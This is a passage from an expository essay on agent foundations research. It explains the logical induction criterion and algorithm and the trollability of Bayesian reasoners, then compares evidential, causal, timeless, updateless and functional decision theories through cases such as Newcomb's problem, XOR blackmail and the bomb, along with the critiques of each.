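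A programmer could pass the original test by writing 30.1% into the program, so the generalised test covers every sequence of sentences that looks like tosses of a biased coin. A sequence looks like this if no quick program can pick out a part of it where the frequency of true sentences differs noticeably from the overall frequency. The allowed gap after *m* sentences shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*m*, as it would for real coin tosses.

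The 2015 algorithm passes the generalised test. It works like a contest over each candidate probability for a sentence. A challenger picks a class of similar sentences, and a defender narrows the class. The candidate scores well if it is close to the fraction of true sentences among those in the narrower class that the algorithm has had time to settle. The algorithm gives more weight to classes that short programs can describe, and returns the candidate whose score under its worst challenge is highest.

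This procedure does not tie the probability of a sentence to the probabilities of its consequences. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues could not tell whether the algorithm settles on a value for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. They also left open whether any program could both pass the generalised test and approach a coherent assignment. In 2016, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and others proposed *inductive coherence*, which dealt with logical relations instead. It is one of several weakened forms of coherence for limited reasoners, who should not, for example, give two sentences a total probability of more than 1 once they know that the sentences can't both be true. Researchers therefore had one method for learning frequencies and another for respecting logical relations, but no obvious way to combine them.

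### The logical induction criterion

*Logical Induction* replaced the separate requirements with a single condition on a market. It has the following parts:

1. **Prices.** On each day *n*, every sentence has a price between $0 and $1. A share in the sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.70 represents a probability of 70%.
2. **Proofs.** A theorem prover keeps a list of sentences it has established and adds to it over time.
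3. **Traders.** A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell. Its decisions may depend on all the prices so far, but they must vary continuously with them, so a tiny change in a price cannot cause a sudden jump in an order.
4. **Efficiency.** An efficient trader works out its strategy for day *n* in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
5. **Net worth.** Take every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the list of proofs so far and basic logic. Each labelling gives a value for the trader's cash and shares.
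6. **Exploitation.** A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit.

A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. Unlike de Finetti's bookmaker, who could know anything, these traders have limited time to calculate.

Suppose a sentence costs $0.70 and its negation $0.50. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.20. Exactly one of the two is true, so the trader owes $1 and keeps $0.20, whichever one it is and whatever the sentences are about. If the prices stayed like this forever, the trader would make $0.20 a day without risk, so a logical inductor's prices for a sentence and its negation must eventually add up to almost exactly $1.

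Suppose that 10% of a class of sentences about distant digits of π are true, but a share in each one costs only $0.05. A trader buys one share, waits for a proof or disproof, and then buys another. Twenty purchases cost $1, and on average two of them pay $1 each, for a profit of $1. Because the trader never holds more than one unsettled share, it risks only $0.05 at a time. If the frequency settles at 10%, its profits grow without limit while its losses stay bounded, even if it has a run of bad luck. At a price of $0.15, a trader could profit by selling instead. The price must therefore approach $0.10, unless some efficient method can predict the digits better. Once the theorem prover has settled a sentence, that sentence's price moves towards $0 or $1.

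Traders can profit even from sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. Ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30 cost $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list of proved sentences, the shares are together worth at least $10 under every remaining labelling of sentences as true or false.

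The continuity condition deals with paradoxical sentences such as "the price of this sentence today is less than $0.50". This sentence is true at any price below $0.50, so a trader should buy, and false at $0.50 or above, so a trader should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, they could profit at any price. A continuous strategy has to pass through a price at which the trader does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues put continuity into the definition of a trader because their proof depends on it, as Lakatos's teacher did with the conditions on polyhedra.

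### How the algorithm finds the prices

The algorithm starts with the simpler task of setting prices against one trader. Given any list of prices, an adjustment raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the trader would buy and lowers it by the number the trader would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the trader's strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot make a profit. The algorithm searches for a close approximation, at which the trader gains no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*. Over all days, these gains add up to less than $1.

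The next task is to combine all efficient traders into one. A program can list them by pairing every program with every time limit. The algorithm gives each trader a series of budgets, $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down its orders so that it can't lose more than its budget. It then multiplies the orders of trader *k* with budget *b* by 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾ and adds all the orders together. The combined trader can never lose more than $2.

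If an efficient trader could make unlimited profits, the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of them, minus at most $2, and so would make unlimited profits too. But the algorithm sets each day's prices so that the combined trader gains less than $1 in total. Therefore, no efficient trader exploits the market.

### Ten requirements from two

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 desiderata from earlier work. They designed the algorithm to meet only two of them and proved that the criterion implies formal versions of ten others.

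| Desideratum | What it asks for | Do logical inductors meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computable approximability | A program can calculate and refine the probabilities | Yes, by design |
| Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book in practice | Yes, by design |
| Coherence in the limit | Full consistency after unlimited time | Yes, as a consequence |
| Approximate coherence | Respect for logical relations before proof | Yes, as a consequence |
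| Statistical patterns | Probabilities that match the frequency of similar truths | Yes, as a consequence |
| Calibration | 80% of claims with probability 80% are true | Yes, as a consequence |
| Non-dogmatism | No lasting certainty without a proof | Yes, as a consequence |
| Uniform non-dogmatism | Some probability for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | Yes, as a consequence |
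| Universal inductivity | In the limit, prediction comparable to Solomonoff's ideal method | Yes, as a consequence |
| Approximate Bayesianism | Well-behaved conditional probabilities | Yes, as a consequence |
| Introspection | Accurate beliefs about one's own beliefs | Yes, as a consequence |
| Self-trust | Confidence that later beliefs will be more accurate | Yes, as a consequence |
| Gaifman inductivity | Certainty about a generalisation after seeing all its cases | No |
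| Efficiency | A practical running time | No |
| Decision rationality | Calculation directed at the question that matters | No |
| Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers about what would follow from a falsehood | Unclear |
| Use of old evidence | Credit for a new theory that explains old facts | Unclear |

The derivations follow the pattern of the two trades. If the prices lacked one of the ten properties, some efficient trader could exploit them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on the *n*th input proves the *n*th statement, that the output for that input is 0, 1 or 2, but this may take far longer than *n* days. A trader can buy these statements whenever they are cheap and wait for the proofs. The price of the *n*th statement on day *n* must therefore approach $1 as *n* grows, even if the program finishes much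 later.

Sawin and Demski's proof meant that Garrabrant and colleagues had to give something up, and the same example illustrates that they gave up Gaifman's form of generalisation. The price of each individual statement approaches $1, but the price of the general statement never does, because a logical inductor's prices approach $1 only for provable statements.

"Logical Induction" also revises the definition of calibration because of a counterexample. In it, sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a block are either all true or all false, depending on whether a very distant digit of π, different for each block, is even. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give every sentence a probability of 50%. But if the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the sentences up to that point are true, and if the block of 10,000 is then false, the fraction falls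 to 10% or less. The reasoner seems badly calibrated at almost every point despite having made no mistake. The paper therefore proves that if the fraction of true sentences among those given a probability of about 80% converges, it converges to about 80%, and that if it doesn't converge, it still keeps returning close to 80%.

Garrabrant and colleagues take the ten derivations as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is. This evidence is fairly strong, because several of the requirements are decades older than the criterion, so nobody chose them to fit it. But the same team compiled the list and chose the formal versions, and calibration illustrates how far a formal version can be from the original wording. The team acknowledges that people can disagree about how well the algorithm meets requirements that it satisfies only in the limit.

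### Guarantees without deadlines

The criterion forbids unlimited profits but allows any finite amount. If the prices of a sentence and its negation stayed at $0.70 and $0.50 for a million days, the trader in the example would make $200,000. A logical inductor could behave this way, as long as it improved afterwards.

No program can calculate a general deadline for the improvement, either. Suppose a program could take any provable sentence and any threshold below $1, such as $0.99, and work out a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that threshold. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a price that is below a threshold after its deadline. Every unprovable sentence would eventually miss a deadline, because its price does not approach $1. But Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no program can decide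 provability for theories as strong as arithmetic.

The algorithm is also very inefficient. It runs a growing collection of traders and finds prices by trying possible lists of them one by one. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as abysmal and don't intend it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction from the 1960s. No computer can carry out that method, but its idea of weighing many predictors against one another is now common in statistics and machine learning. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory also sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do, and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task requires. An engineer therefore can't use it to predict what a particular system will be unable to work out.

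### Misleading a reasoner with true theorems

A logical inductor sets new probabilities every day instead of applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, to each new proof. Demski looked for a reasoner that would use Bayes' rule, because an agent that changed its beliefs in any other way might want to rewrite itself. But the post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves that anyone who controls which proofs such a reasoner sees can manipulate it without telling it anything false.

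The simplest version of the argument comes mainly from Garrabrant. Suppose that the reasoner gives a sentence *x* a probability of 50%.

1. The troll finds a theorem *y* that the reasoner considers at most 50% likely if *x* is true. At least one such theorem must exist, because otherwise the reasoner's probabilities would provide a program for separating theorems from disprovable sentences, which is impossible.
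2. The troll proves "*x* implies *y*". This is true because *y* is a theorem, whatever *x* says.
3. If *x* is false, "*x* implies *y*" is automatically true. If *x* is true, the reasoner thought it at most 50% likely. The proof therefore counts against *x*, and the probability of *x* falls from 50% to 33% or less.

Ten such proofs push the probability below 0.1%. The troll can then use the same trick on "not *x*" to push the probability of *x* back up, and can keep repeating this until somebody proves or disproves *x*. The result applies to any computable set of probabilities that obeys basic logic and gives every theorem a probability above 0. Demski worried less about malicious trolls than about reasoners misleading themselves through the order in which they happened to find proofs.

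Someone at MIRI suggested that the problem came from ignoring how the information was chosen. A person who sees ten red balls from a pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether somebody picked them at random. The post *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's repair along these lines. It uses Demski's method of choosing random sentences and treats the order of choice as the order in which proofs arrive. The reasoner now learns "sentence number 12 is *s*" instead of just "*s* is true".

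Any sentence that is still undecided could be chosen next, so its probability can never fall below its chance of being chosen. If that chance is one in a thousand for both *x* and "not *x*", the probability of *x* stays between 0.1% and 99.9%. This range still allows large swings, but the post also proves that the probabilities eventually settle on values that do not depend on the order of the proofs. Demski's theorem remains true, because it covers only reasoners that ignore the order.

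Trolling cannot keep a logical inductor's prices swinging forever. If the price of a sentence kept moving between $0.40 and $0.60, an efficient trader could buy low and sell high forever, so the price has to settle whatever order the proofs come in. The early swings can still be misleading, since the criterion doesn't limit how long they last.

### From beliefs to decisions

A logical inductor is not a method for making decisions. An agent with a deadline needs to concentrate on the calculations that matter for its choice, but the algorithm cannot focus its computation on a particular question.

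An agent may also need to reason from statements that are provably false. In 1993 a mathematician could explain what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, such as the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves. Once Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem, anything could be derived from its falsity, including 1 = 2. An agent whose program determines its action faces the same difficulty when it asks what would happen if it acted differently. Garrabrant and colleagues see reasons to hope that a logical inductor gives sensible answers before the statement is disproved, but they have no theorem to support this. In the limit, the inductor assigns the false statement probability 0, and nothing guarantees that probabilities conditional on it will be reasonable.

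*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar approach to choices. Its agent considers hypotheses that promise some level of reward. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the reward they promise. The theory does not assume that the agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs. That assumption leads to contradictions when the environment contains a description of the agent, as it does when other players predict its actions. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a result about which strategies such agents can settle on when they play against one another. Like the 2016 criterion, the 2023 criterion concerns an infinite future. An agent that must keep testing every hypothesis may also act on a bad one, which is a serious drawback if a single mistake can cause irreversible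 harm.

In 2026 researchers still disagreed about how much of the problem remained. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one way for a program to adjust its confidence that another program will cooperate before the relevant proofs are complete. Mercier and colleagues consider it unknown how to define a computable probability function that learns logic, and they don't cite *Logical Induction*. They start from two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a logic of science: the language must be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and the probabilities must be accessible.

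To avoid the conflict with Tarski's theorem, they require probability 1 only for what is provable, not for everything that is true. A program can then approach suitable probabilities in the limit, but no program can calculate them to a chosen accuracy, or even produce estimates that approach them steadily from below. Mercier and colleagues consider such probabilities useless to finite reasoners, because nobody can ever tell how close the current estimate is. The final prices of a logical inductor have the same defect. Each day's prices are computable, however, because the impossibility proof assumes that every theorem has probability 1, and the prices on a given day don't have to meet that condition.

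## Decision theories revised case by case

Two agents with the same beliefs and preferences can still choose differently. To calculate an action's expected utility, an agent needs the probability of each outcome *if* it takes that action, and agents can interpret that "if" in different ways.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent treats its own action as evidence. It supposes it has learned that it took action *a*, and works out what else is then likely. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it considers only what the action would bring about. It imagines changing the action, follows the effects forward, and leaves everything else as it was. In Judea Pearl's do notation, which Carey and Everitt also used, the two rules are:

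- **EDT:** choose the *a* with the highest E[U | A = *a*]
- **CDT:** choose the *a* with the highest E[U | do(A = *a*)]

The decision theories agree whenever an action is correlated only with its effects, as in most everyday choices. Philosophers therefore compare them using invented cases in which an action is correlated with something it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

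Robert Nozick published the best-known case, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box. Otherwise, she has left it empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare how the two kinds of agent reason. For an EDT agent, taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full:

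- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The EDT agent takes one box. A CDT agent takes both, because it reasons that its choice cannot change what is already in them. If *p* is the chance that the opaque box is full, taking only that box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. The predictor usually foresees this choice and leaves the opaque box empty, so the CDT agent usually gets only $1,000.

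The smoking lesion is the matching case against EDT. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and surviving is worth $1,000,000. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, the EDT agent calculates the same values as before, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. It refrains, although this does nothing for its health, while the CDT agent smokes.

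Defenders of EDT respond with the tickle defence, which says that an agent who notices a craving for cigarettes already has the evidence about the lesion, so lighting one adds nothing to it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, also argue that if everyone followed it, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. The example needs an agent who doesn't know its own desires, and who lives among people who decide by a different rule without realising it. They call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it, but they still wanted a better counterexample to EDT.

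### Timeless decision theory

An agent that took one box and smoked would do best on average, but neither EDT agents nor CDT agents do both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, argued in 2010 that this combination is consistent. Suppose someone offers a CDT agent two binding commitments in advance, one to take a single box and one never to smoke. The agent would accept the first because it would cause the predictor to fill the box, but refuse the second because it would have no effect on whether the agent gets cancer. The two cases therefore differ even by causal standards, because the predictor bases her prediction on a model of how the agent reasons, while the lesion involves no such model.

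Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), which MIRI dates to 2009, builds on this difference. A TDT agent treats its choice as the output of an abstract computation that may run in more than one place. Two working calculators will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if the predictor has an accurate model of the agent, the same computation runs in the model. The agent therefore expects that the opaque box is probably full if it takes only that box and probably empty if it takes both, so it takes one. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent smokes because the lesion doesn't run the computation.

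The same reasoning lets identical agents cooperate. Suppose two of them, in separate rooms, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, that agent gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT agents both defect, but TDT agents both cooperate because each considers only the cases in which their choices match.

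### Counterfactual mugging

Before it chooses, a TDT agent still updates its beliefs on what it has seen. In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, also from 2009, this lowers the agent's expected winnings. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails.

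Suppose the coin has landed tails. Paying now would only lose $100, so an agent that updates on the result refuses. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing.

*Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the fault as dynamic inconsistency, meaning that an agent would commit in advance to a different choice from the one it makes at the time. CDT and EDT agents both have this fault. A CDT agent will commit to paying only before the predictor examines it, while the commitment can still affect the prediction, but an EDT agent will commit at any time until it sees the coin.

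Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent problem without the strange predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his honest probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Showing a low card reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 on each of those, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she hides low cards too, Bob can't tell when the card is high, so his probability is always 50% and she always loses 25 cents.

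### Updateless decision theory and its first bug

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a theory that handles such cases, updateless decision theory (UDT), in 2009. Yudkowsky had been slow to publish the details of TDT, and Dai tried to put together an alternative from ideas in circulation on LessWrong. In the first version, now called UDT 1.0, an agent that observes *x* chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

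E[U | the agent outputs *a* on input *x*]

The agent calculates this average using the probabilities it had before observing anything. The observation determines which input the agent is responding to, but it doesn't rule out any possible world. After seeing tails, the agent still gives the worlds where the coin lands heads their original weight, so it pays the $100.

Dai then found a counterexample in which someone has just copied an agent and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

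Copy 1 has to work out what its output on input 1 implies about the output on input 2. There are two ways this could go:

- Choosing A on input 1 might imply A on input 2. By symmetry, B would then imply B. The copies would always match, and both options would be worth nothing.
- Choosing A on input 1 might imply B on input 2. By symmetry, B would then imply A. Both options now seem to be worth $10, so the agent has no reason to prefer either and might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

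Dai had tacitly assumed that choosing the best output for each input would add up to the best policy, where a policy is a complete rule that gives an action for every possible observation. The example shows that it need not. In the repaired version, UDT 1.1, each copy puts its number aside and compares whole policies:

| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
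| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A if numbered 1, B if numbered 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B if numbered 1, A if numbered 2 | B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Since the copies run the same program, they break the tie in the same way, for example by taking whichever comes first in the list. Each then looks up its own number in that policy, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. Under UDT 1.0, the tie was between actions, so breaking it in the same way made both copies choose the same action and fail, whereas a single policy can assign them different actions.

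The fault also occurs without ties. In another example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. A UDT 1.0 agent that expects to choose $10 in the other case may choose $10 in this one too, while a UDT 1.1 agent always chooses $20.

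Not everyone accepted that the example of the two copies refuted UDT 1.0. One reader pointed out that an agent with suitable beliefs about its own outputs would choose correctly under the original rule. Another called this cheating, because the beliefs would have to contain the answer from the start. The defence keeps the original rule but moves the difficulty into the agent's beliefs, and nobody had a method for finding the right ones. Dai's repair is closer to lemma incorporation, since it identifies the hidden assumption that failed and removes the need for it.

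The repair works for copies with the same program and preferences. Dai was pessimistic about coordination between agents that differ in either, because reasoning about logical connections had failed to coordinate even two identical copies.

### Functional decision theory and XOR blackmail

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT), which Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe as a successor to TDT and a generalisation of UDT. An FDT agent that observes *x* chooses the *a* with the highest value of

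E[U | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*)]

The formula for functional decision theory (FDT) has the same form as CDT's, but the agent imagines changing the output of its decision function instead of its physical action. Anything that depends on that output, including an accurate prediction of it, changes too, and everything else stays the same. The formula selects one action at a time, as UDT 1.0 does, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that selects a whole policy.

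For their case against EDT, they replaced the smoking lesion with XOR blackmail, a problem from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether it's true. He then sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- The house has no termites, and she will pay when she gets the letter.
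- The house has termites, and she will not pay when she gets the letter.

The letter explains all this. If she follows EDT, she reasons that paying would mean she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing would mean she has them and loses $1,000,000. She pays, although the money has no effect on the termites. If 1% of houses have them, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
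|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Gets the letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Gets the letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

A CDT agent refuses to pay because paying cannot get rid of termites. An FDT agent also refuses, because the output of its decision function affects whether it gets the letter but not whether it has termites.

The blackmail case is a better counterexample to EDT than the smoking lesion. The homeowner knows her own desires, and the tickle defence does not help her, because she pays even if she understands perfectly how she decides. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) also argues that the changes to EDT that allow an agent to smoke do not stop it from paying the blackmailer. Another repair seems possible, though. By the table's figures, an agent that still treated its actions as evidence but chose its policy before seeing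 the letter would refuse, because refusing has an expected loss of $10,000 and paying has one of $10,990. The case therefore counts against updating on the letter at least as much as against treating actions as evidence.

FDT agents do better than CDT and EDT agents in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to the city only if they will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She detects lies with 99% accuracy. CDT and EDT agents would see nothing to gain by paying once they reached the city, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind. An FDT agent would pay, so it usually gets the ride.

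### Blackmail, procreation and a bomb

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, reviewed the FDT paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. His *On Functional Decision Theory* objects to refusing to pay a blackmailer $1 when refusal means certain ruin. An FDT agent refuses because blackmailers usually leave such agents alone. Schwarz replies that this agent is already being blackmailed, so it can no longer avoid blackmail. He also points out that people can build an agent that resists blackmail without changing its decision theory. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay, and a CDT agent that cared about its twin would cooperate with it in a prisoner's dilemma.

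In another of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the son would probably not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. As an FDT agent, he therefore has children and lives a worse life than a CDT agent would. One reader objected that if the link between father and son were certain, the story would need an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned the same way. Schwarz answered that the link was never meant to be certain, and that he saw no statistical sense in which FDT agents did better in this case.

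William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives a more extreme example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She was wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted "right", so the bomb is on the left. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice cannot affect its reputation.

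An FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death. Judged in advance, a policy of taking the right box costs $100 and a policy of taking the left box carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death, so left is the better policy unless the agent values its life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill considers FDT's recommendation absurd and proposes, as a basic requirement, that someone who knows exactly what each option will yield should choose the best one.

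Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, rejected this requirement. He compared the agent to a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. The problem states how often the predictor errs, so it also describes the cases where the agent saves $100, and Demski thought a decision theory should count them. MacAskill suspected that such a standard would require people to ignore what they learn. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches and then found they preferred hummus would have to keep choosing avocado. Demski replied that policies can respond to information. By the person's original beliefs, the best policy is to choose whichever sandwich they turn out to like.

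Another commenter thought that one version of the bomb case does succeed against UDT. In this version, the predictor's simulation also saw a bomb, so an agent that sees one can't tell whether it is the real person or the simulation. If it cares only about itself, it should take the right box, because a real person survives by doing so and a simulation loses nothing either way. UDT cannot express such selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter considered this a problem for a theory of human choice, but not for the design of an AI, which need not have selfish values.

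### Logical counterfactuals

An FDT agent must use a logical counterfactual to imagine its decision function giving a different output. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if a fixed computation had a different output, which is like asking what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336.

Functional decision theory (FDT) requires an agent to suppose that its decision function has a particular output, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they cannot define this operation. Their formula works only if someone gives the agent a graph showing what depends on that output. Pearl explained how to learn a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, though they are encouraged that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may be false.

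Schwarz draws the opposite lesson from mathematics, where anything follows from a provably false supposition, such as the supposition that Fermat's last theorem is false. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking two boxes, the opaque box would be both empty and full. The agent's probabilities would also become incoherent, because it would still be certain of the basic arithmetic that refutes the supposition. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes two boxes, which is logically possible.

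MacAskill asks what makes two physical processes instances of the same computation. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. It computes the same thing as ours if the sign means "positive" there, and something different if it means "negative". MacAskill sees no further fact that could settle which computation it runs, so it may also be unsettled whether a predictor runs the agent's computation. Other predictors clearly do not run it, such as one that simply knows that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two. An FDT agent would probably treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes, which weakens the theory's claim to explain why taking one box is right.

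Demski accepted that specifying logical counterfactuals was a serious difficulty and thought it would be damning if another theory could avoid it, but he argued that none can. If the world follows mathematical laws, a CDT agent that imagines acting differently is also imagining a mathematical falsehood, and an EDT agent that can prove what it will do has to condition on an event with probability zero to consider doing anything else. One commenter disputed the point about CDT, arguing that a physicist can ask what would happen if someone changed a system's state at a given moment without supposing that any mathematics is false. Demski treated the example of the Scots as adding a requirement for a future definition of logical counterfactuals, not as refuting the project.

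Researchers have tried several definitions of counterfactuals. Demski found that conditional probabilities from a logical inductor lead to the same choices as FDT only in some problems. Proof-based versions of UDT, which use whatever the agent can prove about its actions, also fail in some cases. Even real experiments can give an agent the wrong counterfactuals. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that learns by occasionally acting at random and applies for a job as a security guard with an employer who can read its program. A rare random theft may go unpunished, so the agent could learn that stealing is worthwhile. But if it stole as a matter of policy, the employer would see this in its program and never hire it.

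No definition had won general acceptance by mid-2026, and people were still publishing attacks on FDT and defences of it. A proposal from July 2026 treats theories like FDT as advice about commitments, separate from the question of which act is rational. On this view, an agent should commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. This makes the advice about the bomb easier to understand, but it doesn't supply the missing definition. To know what to commit to, an agent still has to work out how others similar but not identical to it would respond.

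### What counts as a counterexample

A CDT agent's poor result in Newcomb's problem refutes CDT only if taking both boxes is a mistake. Many defenders of CDT deny that it is. They say that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that anyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than they would have got by taking only the opaque box.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards people for what they do, however they reach the decision. They propose judging theories by how much utility their followers obtain in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour. They admit they have no exact definition of fairness. For example, if someone punishes anybody who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent, the punishment depends only on actions, yet that agent will always lose and a CDT agent might not. Schwarz objects that a defender of CDT can call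 Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the payoff depends on the contents of a box that the agent cannot control.

Schwarz would compare how agents do across many decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. By that test, selfish CDT agents usually do better, since they pay the $1 and avoid ruin. He admits he cannot prove his test is the right one. MacAskill thinks the two sides are answering different questions. CDT and EDT are meant to identify the right act, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly discuss which procedure an agent would do best to have. A defender of CDT can consistently hold that it is good to be a cooperative person and that defecting is still the right act. Demski replies that UDT has a clear standard of success, the highest expected utility by the agent's prior beliefs. The standard is clear, but UDT 1.1 meets it by definition, so people who judge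 acts by what the agent now knows have no reason to switch to UDT because of it.

Soares and Levinstein tried to get past the disagreement with cases they expected to be less controversial. In one, Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." Death is a perfect predictor and chose yesterday which city to wait in. The man values his life at $1,000 and can flee to Aleppo for $1. If he follows CDT and is 90% sure that he will stay, staying seems to be worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. But as he becomes more inclined to flee, he has more reason to think that Death is waiting in Aleppo. On one account of CDT, he stops changing his mind when he is 50.05% sure of staying. He dies whichever city he chooses, because Death predicted his choice.

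Yudkowsky and Soares add an offer to a version of the Death in Damascus problem where the man's life is worth $1,000,000. For $1, he can buy a truly random coin that Death cannot predict, which would give him a real 50% chance of survival. The CDT agent refuses because it treats Death's location as independent of its own, and so acts as if it already had about a 50% chance.

This may be the hardest case for CDT, but it did not end the debate. Schwarz writes that most defenders of CDT would not accept that the theory gets such cases wrong, and that he knows of no case where CDT, properly stated, gives a problematic answer. In his blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, he considers two linked bets on which a CDT agent makes a pair of choices that it knows in advance is worse than another available pair. He defends CDT on the grounds that an agent should do as well as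 it can in its present situation. Soares and Levinstein call the counterexamples to both EDT and CDT "fatal" in their 2017 abstract, but they drop that word in the abstract of the journal version, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

The two-copies case was more effective because UDT 1.0 failed by a standard Dai already accepted. Dai wanted agents to follow the policy that would have looked best in advance, and two copies that both choose A do not follow it. People who judge policies in advance and people who judge acts at the time do not share such a standard.

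UDT also has a limit that its supporters recognise. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every possible situation, but a real agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along. In 2023 Dai concluded that UDT had left decision theory more puzzling than before, with several open problems instead of one.

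## Agents that reason by proof

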